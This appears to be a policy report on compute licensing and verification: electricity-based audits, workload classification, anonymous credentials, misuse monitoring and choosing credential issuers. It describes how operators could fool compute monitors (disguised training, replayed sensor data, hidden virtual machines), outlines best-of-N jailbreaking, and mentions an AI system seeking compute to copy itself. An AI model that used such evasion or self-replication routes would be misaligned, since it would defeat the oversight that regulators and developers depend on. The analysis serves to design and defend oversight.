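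The shortfall matters because it can hide a surplus elsewhere. If unregistered chips in the same building did about 4,300 chip-weeks of work, the two errors would cancel and the site's total would return to 3.70 million kWh. Separate meters for each server would expose both errors, but they cost more. A few standard meters can cover a whole data centre, while Baker and colleagues note that precise readings for individual chips may need a new part between each chip and its power supply.

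#### Repeated computation

In the last case, all four records agree, but the operator can still mislead the auditor. At 4 × 10^14 hardware FLOP per second, 30,000 chip-weeks come to 7.3 × 10^24 hardware FLOP. The operator declares a training run of 5.4 × 10^24 model FLOP and attributes the difference to repeated calculations. If the run didn't repeat any calculations, the chips could have done another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP of undeclared work.

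The operator had licences for all of this work but concealed what some of it was for. This matters if the regulator approved a particular training run or applies its threshold to model FLOP.

Checking the claim requires examining the job itself. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists keeping logs of what chips do and rerunning a fraction of the work on hardware both sides trust. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could also inflate its declared work by submitting the same job twice or adding calculations it never ran. They suggest searching for duplicates, inspecting the code, and requiring the rerun to reproduce intermediate results as well as final ones. They consider unused calculations the hardest of these to detect.

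### How exact is the physical evidence?

The electricity figures above are based on every working chip drawing the same power, but a chip's power draw depends on the kind of arithmetic it does, how often it fetches data from memory, its clock speed and its temperature. Baker and colleagues mention that Meta saw the output of a training cluster vary by 1–2% with the time of day.

They describe a way to avoid converting electricity into FLOP, in which the auditor uses the meters only to count active chip-hours. The auditor then calculates how many the declared work should have taken:

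chip-hours accounted for = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × utilisation)

The operator has to explain any chip-days left over. The weak point is the utilisation figure. Suppose a developer declares a run of 10^26 FLOP and the auditor assumes 40% utilisation, which accounts for 2.9 million chip-days. If the developer actually reached 50%, it could have used the same chip-days to do another 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in secret, two and a half times the EU's threshold. If the auditor assumes 50% to prevent this, an honest developer at 40% has 580,000 chip-days that it can't explain. Baker and colleagues propose that the auditor estimate the best utilisation achievable in practice and offer honest operators technical help to reach it.

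The proposed alternative converts electricity into hardware FLOP, using an estimate of how many operations the chip performs per unit of energy. A rule then limits how many hardware FLOP an operator may claim for each model FLOP. Banning repeated calculations altogether would simplify the accounting but make training much less efficient. The limit is more practical for inference, where hardware and model FLOP are normally equal.

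A small percentage error also becomes serious in a large fleet. In the 10,000-chip example, a 5% error in the electricity reading could hide about 1,600 chip-weeks. In a country with a million chips, 5% is 50,000 chips, enough to complete the 10^26 run in 58 days. Auditors would therefore need tighter tolerances as the number of chips grew, or a separate balance for each site.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest a looser check for the AI Act in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service. The regulator would compare two estimates of training FLOP, one based on the developer's hardware and the other on the model's size. The second estimate usually assumes six operations per parameter for each text token, so a model with a trillion parameters trained on 16.7 trillion tokens needs about 10^26 FLOP. A third estimate could come from the electricity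 used.

Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues describe a gap of more than tenfold as implausible. The check would therefore expose a wildly false declaration but could easily miss a developer that was licensed for 10^26 FLOP but used twice that.

#### What a cloud provider already knows

When a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider has separate records. *Governing Through the Cloud* distinguished two estimates of compute use that a provider could make. The theoretical estimate multiplies the number of chips rented by their peak speed, the rental time and an assumed utilisation. It requires only the provider's billing records, which the customer would find very hard to alter. The empirical estimate uses measurements such as operation counters, power, and traffic between chips. Both give an upper limit for any one job, because the customer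 may have run several.

Billing records would be a strong check on licences. Each chip needs 15 week-long licences to run continuously for 100 days, so a customer who rented 29,000 chips for that long would need 435,000. If the customer had redeemed only 350,000, the provider's logs could show whether chips had stood idle or run without a licence. Billing records are weaker evidence when the developer and the provider belong to the same company. Erben and colleagues note that around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would often need another government's help to see the records.

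### Was the chip training a model or running one?

A regulator might hand out inference licences freely and ration training licences. The auditor would then have to find out whether each chip was used for training or inference, a task known as workload classification.

In 2024 *Governing Through the Cloud* argued that providers could probably recognise frontier training from data they already collected. A large training run occupies tens of thousands of chips, keeps them steadily busy, produces distinctive traffic between them, and exchanges little data with the internet. Earlier classifiers had reached about 95% accuracy at telling AI workloads apart, but mostly on jobs that researchers had run themselves. The paper warned that a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer. A year later, Harack and colleagues wrote that even detailed power readings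 from inside a data centre could not yet reliably identify the workload. Tests in 2026 have done considerably better, at least on single chips and small groups of chips.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded data such as power, temperature and memory use once a second from the built-in sensors of nine NVIDIA chip models. Over 1,404 runs, their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. On the hardest disguised workloads, of kinds it hadn't been trained on, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.

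The operator controls the software that sends those readings to the auditor, and so could invent them or replay old ones from permitted work, as Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They instead clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and sorted its work into training, inference and non-AI jobs with 97% accuracy. To fool the probe, an operator has to change the work itself, and the disguises Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28–69%. With an extra rule for the most difficult disguise, they detected it at least 98% of the time.

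*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes the closest test to a licence audit. Its classifier learns only what the declared work looks like and flags anything else, whereas most classifiers learn from examples of forbidden work. On one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. When short bursts of training alternated with inference, it caught all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds.

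The method depends on an accurate recording of the declared work. When the recording left out idle time, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly while the chip was idle, so inspectors would soon notice the mistake. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Inspectors would therefore need to control what ran on the chip while they were recording.

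Kimpson also recorded one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is too little data to establish a rate, but if each of 29,000 chips raised false alarms that often, there would be about 3,300 an hour. Auditors would have to look for many chips raising alarms at once, as they should during a large training run.

A meter for the whole building would be much simpler to install. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the power use that rises and falls about once a second as thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise they found hid up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day they detected at least 87% of the runs that used it. In small-scale tests, that disguise required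 93–267% more compute to train an equally good model. Kimpson and colleagues have not tried the method on a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms.

#### If the two kinds of work converge

Ansari doubts that the line between training and inference will last. Models increasingly use large amounts of compute while answering. Some training methods also have a model generate huge numbers of answers to learn from, and this step resembles inference in sensor readings. Counting all computation equally towards a licence would avoid the problem, but it would also restrict ordinary use of finished models.

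*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that knowing a model's total training FLOP and the split between training and inference would not be enough to guard against covert development, because these figures show little about whether a developer has followed more detailed rules. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, instead proposes network devices that capture evidence of each job, with compute accounting as a supporting check. The objection to relying on totals is strongest for rules about what a model may learn or do, while a licence that limits only the quantity of compute depends on accurate totals.

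#### Readings that reveal too much

Better sensors also create a privacy problem. Harack and colleagues warn that power readings taken a thousand times a second can leak the data a chip is processing, even when the chip encrypts it. Kimpson's probe took about 200,000 readings a second, and Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million. The building-level meter needs only two readings a second, and Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to steal data from aggregated readings. An auditor could keep the fast readings inside sealed equipment that both sides had inspected, and send the issuer only the number of chip-weeks used under each kind of licence.

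## Can large training runs be detected if usage is hidden from the issuer?

A frontier training run is hard to hide from cloud providers and inspectors. Even an issuer of anonymous credentials may notice one, because it can still count the tokens returned each week. But it can't tell whose run it is, or whether that developer has exceeded its limit.

The conflict has four premises:

1. A rule limits how much compute one developer may use, for example 10^25 FLOP a year.
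2. To apply the rule, somebody has to add up everything the developer uses.
3. Adding it up requires knowing which redemptions came from the same developer.
4. Unlinkable tokens prevent everyone, including the issuer, from knowing this.

If all four are true, nobody can apply the rule by looking at redemptions alone. With tokens worth 10^22 FLOP each, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 10,000 redemptions, which look the same as single redemptions by 10,000 small customers. Nullifiers don't help, because they only show whether someone has reused a token.

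There are at least four ways to detect large training runs even if usage is hidden from the issuer. The issuer can count purchases instead of use, the tokens can reveal a developer who exceeds the limit, a designated party can be given the power to trace tokens, or protected hardware can add up the usage.

### Counting purchases

Blind signing still lets an issuer cap how much each customer buys, as Chaum's bank could. To enforce a limit of 10^25 FLOP a year, a compute authority would stop signing once a developer had bought 1,000 tokens of 10^22 FLOP each that year.

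The tokens would also have to expire. Otherwise a developer could buy 1,000 a year for three years and then use them all on one run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

A cap on each customer works only if nobody can register twice. *SyRA* (2025) describes a signature scheme in which a group of issuers turns a person's existing identity into one unique secret key. The person can use it to create a separate pseudonym for each setting, and nobody can link the pseudonyms. A compute authority could cap each pseudonym without learning the name behind it. This would work less well for companies than for people, since one person can set up a dozen companies with genuine documents.

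### Anonymity up to a limit

Some forms of electronic cash keep payers anonymous unless they cheat. *Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* (2026) gives two examples, a scheme by the cryptographer Stefan Brands and a later one called compact e-cash. In compact e-cash, a customer withdraws a wallet with a fixed number of coins, and the customer's secret determines every coin's serial number. A wallet of 1,000 coins has only 1,000 valid serial numbers, so the 1,001st payment must repeat one. The bank can then identify the customer from the two payments with the same serial number, much as it does with the straight-line method.

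A compute authority that used such wallets would learn nothing about how a developer used its tokens until the developer exceeded 10^25 FLOP. If chips could check online for repeated tokens, they could reject the extra token before doing any work. With isolated chips, the repeat would be detected only after the work was done, as with offline coins.

*Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* also describes its own anonymous token, and proves that redemptions are unlinkable only among coins issued for the same purpose and redeemed for the same transaction. If each compute licence named a site or a type of work, a developer would be anonymous only among developers with the same kind of licence.

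### A party that can trace

The issuer could require every token to contain the developer's name, encrypted so that only a designated tracer can read it. A zero-knowledge proof would show that the encrypted name was correct. The tracer might be a court or a panel of five officials, three of whom must agree, and the law would specify when the tracer could decrypt a name.

Sander and Ta-Shma wanted to avoid giving trustees this kind of power over ordinary shoppers. The objection is weaker when the users are twenty large companies. But cryptography can enforce the quorum and not the conditions for opening a token, so it can't stop three officials who agree to open one for a bad reason.

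### Hardware that reports only the result

Protected hardware could add up a developer's compute use and report to the regulator only whether it was within the limit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* outlines one way to do this with signed receipts for every job. To prove that it hasn't trained a model above a FLOP threshold, a developer would show that none of its jobs contributed to such a run, and that together the jobs account for the full capacity of its data centres. It could do both without revealing the jobs themselves.

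The developer would also want to know that the hardware sends the regulator nothing else. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for AI agents that could help. It keeps a user's data inside protected hardware until the software has recorded exactly what will leave, who will receive it and why. The user can inspect this log, and the provider can't alter it without detection. On an NVIDIA H100, the extra step added about 0.5% to the time an agent took to finish its tasks.

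A similar log could let a developer confirm that its chips had sent the regulator only the words "limit kept", though this use is an inference. Shiina and colleagues don't cover leaks through timing. They also assume that a provider won't leak data through a hidden code, because the log would preserve the evidence. A two-word report would leave little room for such a code.

### Ten companies, one training run

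Suppose ten separately owned companies each buy 900 tokens of 10^22 FLOP, 90% of the yearly limit, and pool them for one run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nine times what any one of them may use alone. At the speed assumed earlier, about 26,000 chips could finish the run in 100 days.

| Answer | What it reveals | What happens to the pooled run |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on purchases | Each developer's name and purchases, to the issuer | It goes ahead, because every purchase is within the cap |
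| Identity revealed above a limit | The name of anyone who overspends | It goes ahead, because nobody overspends |
| Designated tracer | The owner of any token that the tracer opens | The tracer can expose it, but only after something else raises suspicion |
| Hardware that reports the result | Whether each run stayed within the limit | The hardware catches it if it counts the whole run |

Banning companies from transferring tokens wouldn't prevent this, because each company could redeem its own tokens for a share of the work at the same data centre.

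The tracer would need a trigger that doesn't depend on any one developer's total. One option is the number of tokens redeemed at a single data centre, since 9,000 tokens are more than any developer may use. But a large cloud provider might pass that number in an ordinary month by serving unrelated customers, so the tracer would also need evidence that the chips were working on the same job, perhaps from workload classification.

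Hardware has the best chance of detecting a large run because it can apply the limit to the run instead of the buyer. It would have to combine counts from many chips, though, because each of the 26,000 would do only about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The companies could also take turns, with one training the model for 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then passing it to the next. To catch that, a signed running total of training compute would have to travel with the model, and chips would have to block training of any model that lacked one.

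Some developers could avoid a large run. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, relays four known ways to stay under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model, and using more compute when the model answers. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might take only 10^24 if the model made many attempts at each answer. A limit on training wouldn't catch this even if every token identified its owner.

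### Matching purchases to redemptions

Anonymity is weak when there are only a few buyers and they buy very different amounts. Suppose five developers buy tokens in one quarter, and nobody has any left from before:

| Developer | Tokens bought |
|---|---|
| A | 4,000 |
| B | 2,500 |
| C | 900 |
| D | 350 |
| E | 120 |

The issuer can't link any token to its buyer. But if it sees one data centre redeem 3,900 tokens, it knows that some came from developer A, because the other four developers have only 3,870 between them. The most likely explanation is that A is doing a training run of 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

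If A supplied all 3,900 tokens, it has 100 left. When a second data centre redeems 2,480 tokens, the issuer can work out that B supplied some of them, since A, C, D and E could supply at most 1,470. The issuer would learn more from the dates of purchases and redemptions.

If all five developers had to buy 4,000 tokens each, the issuer would learn nothing from the size of a purchase. But it would then have signed 20,000 tokens for work that needs 7,870. Developers could pool the 12,130 spare tokens, which would cover about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than California's threshold for a frontier model.

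This weak anonymity may satisfy a regulator that only wants to spot large runs, but it would not satisfy a developer that chose the tokens to keep its plans secret.

### Recognising users by timing and wording

AI services have far more customers than training clusters do, but each request reveals more about the customer. In the discussion of Crapis and Buterin's proposal, the former Hugging Face engineer argued that a provider could link anonymous requests by measuring each reply's length, initial delay and generation speed. Many services also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and the main model accepts or rejects it. The acceptance rate varies with the subject and type of task, so it could also help the provider link requests. Over many requests, ordinary clustering software could group those from the same user even if the tokens were perfectly unlinkable.

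The engineer pointed to a real flaw in vLLM, a program for running language models. When two requests began with the same text, vLLM reused its earlier calculations, so the second reply started sooner. An observer could use this timing to tell whether two requests shared their first eight text tokens, with an accuracy score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The developers have fixed the flaw, but the engineer expects similar leaks wherever users share a cache and the operator takes no precautions.

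His remedy is the menu of fixed sizes described earlier, at an estimated extra cost of 20–40%. The provider would also pad each reply to the full length to hide timing clues, so that requests of the same size used similar resources.

Fixed credential sizes would be much more wasteful for training than for payments. If sizes went up in steps of ten, a developer planning a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have to buy a credential for 10^26 and leave 70% of it unused. The run might still be the only one using a credential of that size.

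Padding also does nothing to disguise what users write. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) compared anonymous conversations with older ones from known users. Its method, set to mistake no more than 10% of unfamiliar users for known ones, correctly identified at least one conversation for 50–75% of people using coding agents and for up to about 10% of people using a general chatbot. The coding test involved only about 30 known users, against 500–1,500 in the chatbot test, which may explain some of the difference. Software that rewrote the prompts to remove names and personal style did little to prevent identification.

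Ken Liu, who co-created a service for anonymous AI chats, accepts this limitation in Brave's podcast episode *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*. Anonymity protects a user who asks where to get antidepressants in Palo Alto, because the question is sensitive mainly if somebody knows who is asking, but it does little for a user who uploads a CV and then has an hour-long therapy session.

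### Hiding the developer or hiding the work

Anonymous tokens hide who is computing. Confidential computing, which runs programs inside trusted execution environments, hides the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the data and the code. A customer can have either protection without the other. A cloud provider might know which company is renting its chips but have no access to the model, or it might be able to read a request without knowing who sent it.

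Frontier developers probably need to hide their work much more than their identity. Someone who steals the weights gets a finished model without paying to train it. Irregular, an AI security company that wrote a white paper with Anthropic, recommends confidential computing as one part of protecting the weights of dangerous models. A developer's identity is rarely secret, since the developer has to rent buildings, arrange power and eventually announce the model. The size and timing of its next training run may be sensitive, but a regulator can keep those confidential.

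If that judgement is right, much of the conflict between secrecy and compute limits disappears, because an issuer that knows each developer's name can add up that developer's compute without seeing any weights, data or code.

Governments may want to hide more. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that even basic facts such as the location of chips or the amount of compute could reveal strategic information. Anonymous tokens wouldn't help much under a treaty between two governments, because the tokens would have only two possible users. Each government needs to prove that it kept to the treaty's limit without revealing where its chips are or what they ran.

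The board suggests several tools for this, including tamper-detecting meters for power and network traffic, neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together, and confidential computing, though it doubts that confidential computing would be secure against everything a state could do. Experts disagree about whether governments could use hardware to verify each other's AI work. The most optimistic estimated that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

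### What protected hardware can't yet prove

Most trusted execution environments were too small for frontier training when researchers assessed them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes EQTY's system for signing a record of the software and data loaded for training, but the early version covered only a single server. In April 2026, Ansari considered trusted execution environments better suited to checking one chip than a whole frontier run, because NVIDIA had promised broader support for groups of chips only in a future generation.

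Covering more chips would not be enough, because attestation normally describes one virtual machine, a software-based computer that may share its hardware with others. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that an operator could show an auditor one virtual machine that follows the rules while running another that doesn't. The machines are isolated from each other, so software in the first can't report on the second.

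Gloria Z estimates that hiding 1% of a data centre with 10,000 chips would be enough to reach, in about 100 days, 10^24 FLOP, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by MIRI. At the same speed, those 100 chips would need more than three years to reach the 10^25 FLOP limit used in the examples above. But in a country with a million chips, a hidden 1% could reach 10^25 FLOP in 12 days.

An auditor could look for hidden work by giving chips unannounced tests, such as a quick calculation that uses a model the chip is supposed to have in its memory. A chip that had loaded something else couldn't return the result in time. Gloria Z suggests combining such tests with electricity readings, network data and reruns of selected jobs, but says there is no settled design that would limit hidden compute tightly enough.

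Hardware makers are another weak point. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA certify the keys that their chips use for attestation, so anyone who controlled that process could in principle fake a report without having the chip. A hardware maker is in effect another issuer, and a false attestation corresponds to an unrecorded token. Gloria Z doubts that a treaty could rely only on hardware makers from one country.

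### Catching misuse by strangers

A limit on FLOP does little to prevent misuse of a finished model, because misuse may take very little compute. AI companies look for misuse in users' requests, and sometimes they need to see several together. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then ask in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each conversation could be innocent, but together they might reveal a cyberattack.

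Anthropic gives a similar reason for monitoring its most capable models, and mentions best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps rewording a forbidden request until one version gets through. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent. After 300 attempts, the attacker has about a 95% chance of having succeeded at least once. A company that could link the attempts might block the user after ten, when the chance is still below 10%. It couldn't do this with unlinkable tokens, because every attempt would seem to come from a new user.

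Anthropic initially required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days if they used these models. In August, OpenAI previewed a different approach, called Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The system automatically looks for patterns across a customer's interactions, while the customer either stores the content or holds the encryption keys. OpenAI's staff see the type and severity of any alert, but not the content unless the customer chooses to share it.

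The following month, Anthropic changed its policy after businesses objected, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The data can now stay on servers the customer designates.

OpenAI's system is good evidence that companies can catch misuse without reading private data. It doesn't solve the problem of detecting misuse with unlinkable tokens, because it still relies on identifying which interactions belong together.

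Meta's Incognito Chat, announced in May 2026, is closer to an anonymous service. It uses the relay and credentials described earlier, and safety software inside the protected hardware can refuse a request without telling Meta. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, expect this software to miss some ambiguous requests, new jailbreaks, role-play that hides real intent, and harmful requests that build up over many messages. The service also does not retain conversations after they end, which makes a plan spread over several conversations even harder to spot.

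Protected hardware could instead keep a history for each anonymous user that only the safety software could read, though this is an inference and Meta has not announced it. A user's requests could then be linked inside the hardware but not outside it. As another safeguard, Anthropic has suggested requiring a safety classifier's signature before a model can run. That signature would be a compute credential for a single request.

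Hiding usage from a provider can also protect it from blame. Christakis and Swire note that many lawsuits against AI companies depend on what the company knew, and a company that can't read conversations knows less. They argue that accountability would have to move to the design stage, when the company decides what its safety software will refuse. A compute issuer that couldn't see usage would have the same excuse, so a regulator would need to approve its rules before it issued any credentials.

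Some people oppose this monitoring even if it is private. One commenter on *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* warned that it would make government surveillance of everyone drastically easier. The reply was that most people already tell their secrets to AI companies that can read them, so a confidential service would be an improvement.

Both have a point, and much depends on who can change the software. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved challenges. An update could turn a system that reports only cyberattacks into one that reports political opinions. Attestation would show that the software had changed, but somebody would still have to read the new code and be able to refuse it.

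## Who should issue compute credentials, and who would check the issuer?

Whoever issues compute credentials can decide which developers get to train large models. The issuer could be a cloud provider, a chip maker, a national regulator or several states signing jointly. Any of them would need to know who was requesting compute, and an early proposal for establishing this borrows the know-your-customer (KYC) check from banking.

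### A KYC check for compute

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require cloud providers to check their largest customers. The government would set a threshold in total operations, starting around the amount used to train models like GPT-4. Providers could use their billing records to spot customers approaching the threshold and start checking them before they reached it.

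The provider would verify the customer's company registration and identify its directors and beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or substantially controls it. The customer would describe in general terms how it would use the compute. The provider would report customers that matched a high-risk profile, which might include unclear funding, strong ties to a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than leading models normally need. It would keep records of whom it approved and refused, but it wouldn't read anyone's code or data.

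Egan and Heim prefer this to relying on chip export controls alone because a provider can end a rental at any time, but a government can't recall an exported chip. They also point out that the customer might be an AI system seeking compute to copy itself, which a provider could turn away by requiring customers to be real legal entities.

Banking also shows how such a scheme can fail. Between 1972 and 1985, American regulators didn't enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Customers then began splitting their cash into deposits below the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice called structuring, which Congress later made a crime.

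A developer could do the same with compute. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, the developer could split a 4 × 10^25 FLOP run into five stages and rent 8 × 10^24 FLOP from each of five providers. Egan and Heim want providers to share information to catch this, but they note that antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell one another. A single issuer would see all five requests, which is a good reason not to leave issuance to the providers.

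### What Washington has adopted

Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that American cloud providers had no duty to verify customers before renting them advanced chips. The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its export controls, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley.

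The department narrowed that exemption on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers data centres that supply large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to such a data centre anywhere in the world. Exporters and data centres must both investigate who owns their customers. The licence is a legal permission that chips do not check before computing.

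The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance". That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. With the H100 figures used earlier, the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 16) = 750 chips

At 40% utilisation, 750 chips would take about 386 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the rule covers data centres far smaller than those used for frontier training. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold also applies to the combined total of linked data centres, which share work over a network. This should make it harder to split a training run, because sites training together would have to be linked. A customer could still spread unrelated inference jobs across unlinked sites.

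Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule took effect before the public had commented on it, and the comment period runs until 19 January, so the details may change.

On 9 December, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that the House had put three export-control bills into its final version of the annual defence bill, and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the act also addresses remote access and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Match Act would restrict chip-making equipment.

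The third bill is the Chip Security Act, the tracking measure described earlier. Rehman objects that the periodic inspections it allows don't have to be random, so owners who know when inspectors are coming could move smuggled chips out first.

In June, two congressmen introduced a separate bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). None of these measures would create an issuer of compute licences, but together they would give the government much of the information an issuer would need.

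### Four possible issuers

| Issuer | What it can see | Conflict of interest | If it refuses a developer | If it makes a mistake | If a government pressures it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Its own customers, their payments and their chip-hours | It earns money from every approval and may compete with the customer | The developer can try another provider | It may cut off its own customers or approve a shell company | It may cut off anyone the government names |
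| Chip maker | Chip identity numbers and the first buyer | It sells fewer chips if licences are scarce | The owner has no other source of licences for those chips | Its chips may stop in every country | Its home government gains influence over chips abroad |
| National regulator | Anything the law lets it demand | It may favour domestic companies or use licences in foreign policy | The developer can appeal, if the law allows it | All the chips it licenses may stop | Pressure may come from its own government |
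| Several states | Whatever the members agree to share | Members are often rivals | The developer needs enough members to change their minds | Several signers have to miss the mistake | The government has to win over several members |

Cloud providers have the best information about customers, but if they issued credentials, some would be judging their rivals. Google, for example, rents out AI chips and also trains its own frontier models. It would have a reason to delay a competitor's credential, and no independent body would check Google's own use of compute.

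Chip makers could enforce licences more completely than other issuers, but their sales depend on how strict the rules are. The Business Times reports that NVIDIA led a lobbying effort in 2025 that removed an earlier export-control measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill. Regulators may also struggle to get reliable technical advice from a company in this position. Congressman Bill Foster said that NVIDIA's representatives privately told him chip tracking was feasible but never put that in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

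A national regulator has no commercial interest in selling chips, but it may not control its own rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that its November rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. That may be a sensible way to make national security policy, but it would be a poor way to decide which of two competing developers gets a licence.

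#### How many states should have to sign?

Joint signing would stop one government from secretly favouring its own companies, but it could also let one government block licences for other countries' companies. Suppose five states each hold a key. If k of them must sign a licence, any k states can collude to issue whatever licences they like, and any 6 − k states can block any licence by refusing to sign.

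| Signatures required | States needed to issue secretly | States needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

If the rule required three signatures, three close allies could both issue licences and act as the check on the issuer, so the states' independence matters more than their number. A treaty between only two countries is harder still. If one signature is enough, either country can issue licences alone, and if both must sign, either can shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign. A neutral third signer would allow a rule of two out of three, if the two rivals could agree on who that signer should be.

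The states could sign a quarterly allowance for each country instead of voting on every licence. National regulators would then issue licences within that allowance, as minters do under Circle's master minter. A diplomatic dispute mid-quarter wouldn't stop a data centre from renewing its licences, but someone would still have to count what each regulator issued.

### A button that pauses training everywhere

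*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would halt training runs above a compute threshold. Hardware would enforce FLOP caps and licences. Registries and KYC checks would track chips and their users, and governments would limit exports and chip production.

For each kind of control, the proposal separates setting the rules, enforcing them, and checking compliance afterwards. It compares these to the tax code, wage withholding, and audits. A chip that will not run without a licence is like withholding, because it acts before anyone has broken the rule.

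The threshold would have to change as algorithms improved. The proposal suggests testing new models on a broad set of tasks and lowering the threshold when one matches the best earlier performance with less compute. For example, if a new model needed only 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to do what had previously taken 10^25, regulators might cut the threshold to a quarter of its previous level. The proposal doesn't rely on these tests to find every danger directly, since a model may have dangerous abilities that nobody thought to test for.

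The proposal doesn't assume that governments already have the political will or the technology. The signing rule would determine who could impose a pause. If chips need regular renewals and four of five states must approve them, any two states can impose a pause by not signing. Some supporters of a pause might welcome that, but two states could also demand an unrelated concession in return for their signatures.

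One alternative, by inference, is to renew licences automatically at the existing cap unless three states vote to halt them, and to require four votes to raise the cap. Two states could then block an increase in the cap but couldn't switch off everyone else's chips.

### What a payment issuer's duties become

The duties of a stablecoin issuer could apply to a compute issuer with some changes. The versions below are inferences from the stablecoin rules.

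A private company would get permission to issue in much the same way, with the added condition that no developer that needs licences owns it and that it owns no stake in any such developer. A government regulator doesn't need a permit, so the law that creates it would have to list the grounds on which it may refuse a licence. Otherwise it could invent new grounds at any time.

The cap would limit the total FLOP or chip-weeks that the issuer could approve in a period. A legislature or the joint body described above could set it. The rule for dividing it among developers should also be public, because an issuer can stay within the cap and still give almost all of it to one favoured developer.

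Monthly reports would cover licences issued, redeemed and expired. They should also include refusals and decision times, because a rejected developer can't easily show that it waited twenty days for an answer while a rival got one in a day. Stablecoin reports don't need these figures in the same way, since a holder can show that an issuer hasn't paid.

The redemption deadline would become a deadline for the compute issuer to renew a licence or give reasons for refusing. The OCC proposed a limit of two business days for payments, and a compute issuer could have the same limit as long as developers could apply well before their licences ran out.

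The harder question is what should happen if the issuer misses the deadline. Suppose the developer automatically gets one three-day extension. A cluster of 29,000 chips could use it to do:

29,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 259,200 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 3% of the 10^26 run described earlier. Without the extension, the issuer's delay would leave the cluster idle for three days. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the developer would lose about $4.2 million. An extension seems the better default for ordinary training, as long as a separate authority could still halt a run it considered dangerous.

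The rule for runs on payment tokens would also be useful here. Developers who expected a halt would all try to renew their credentials early. Once requests passed a published level, the issuer could get more time to process them, but it would have to apply the same delay to everyone so that it couldn't serve favoured developers first.

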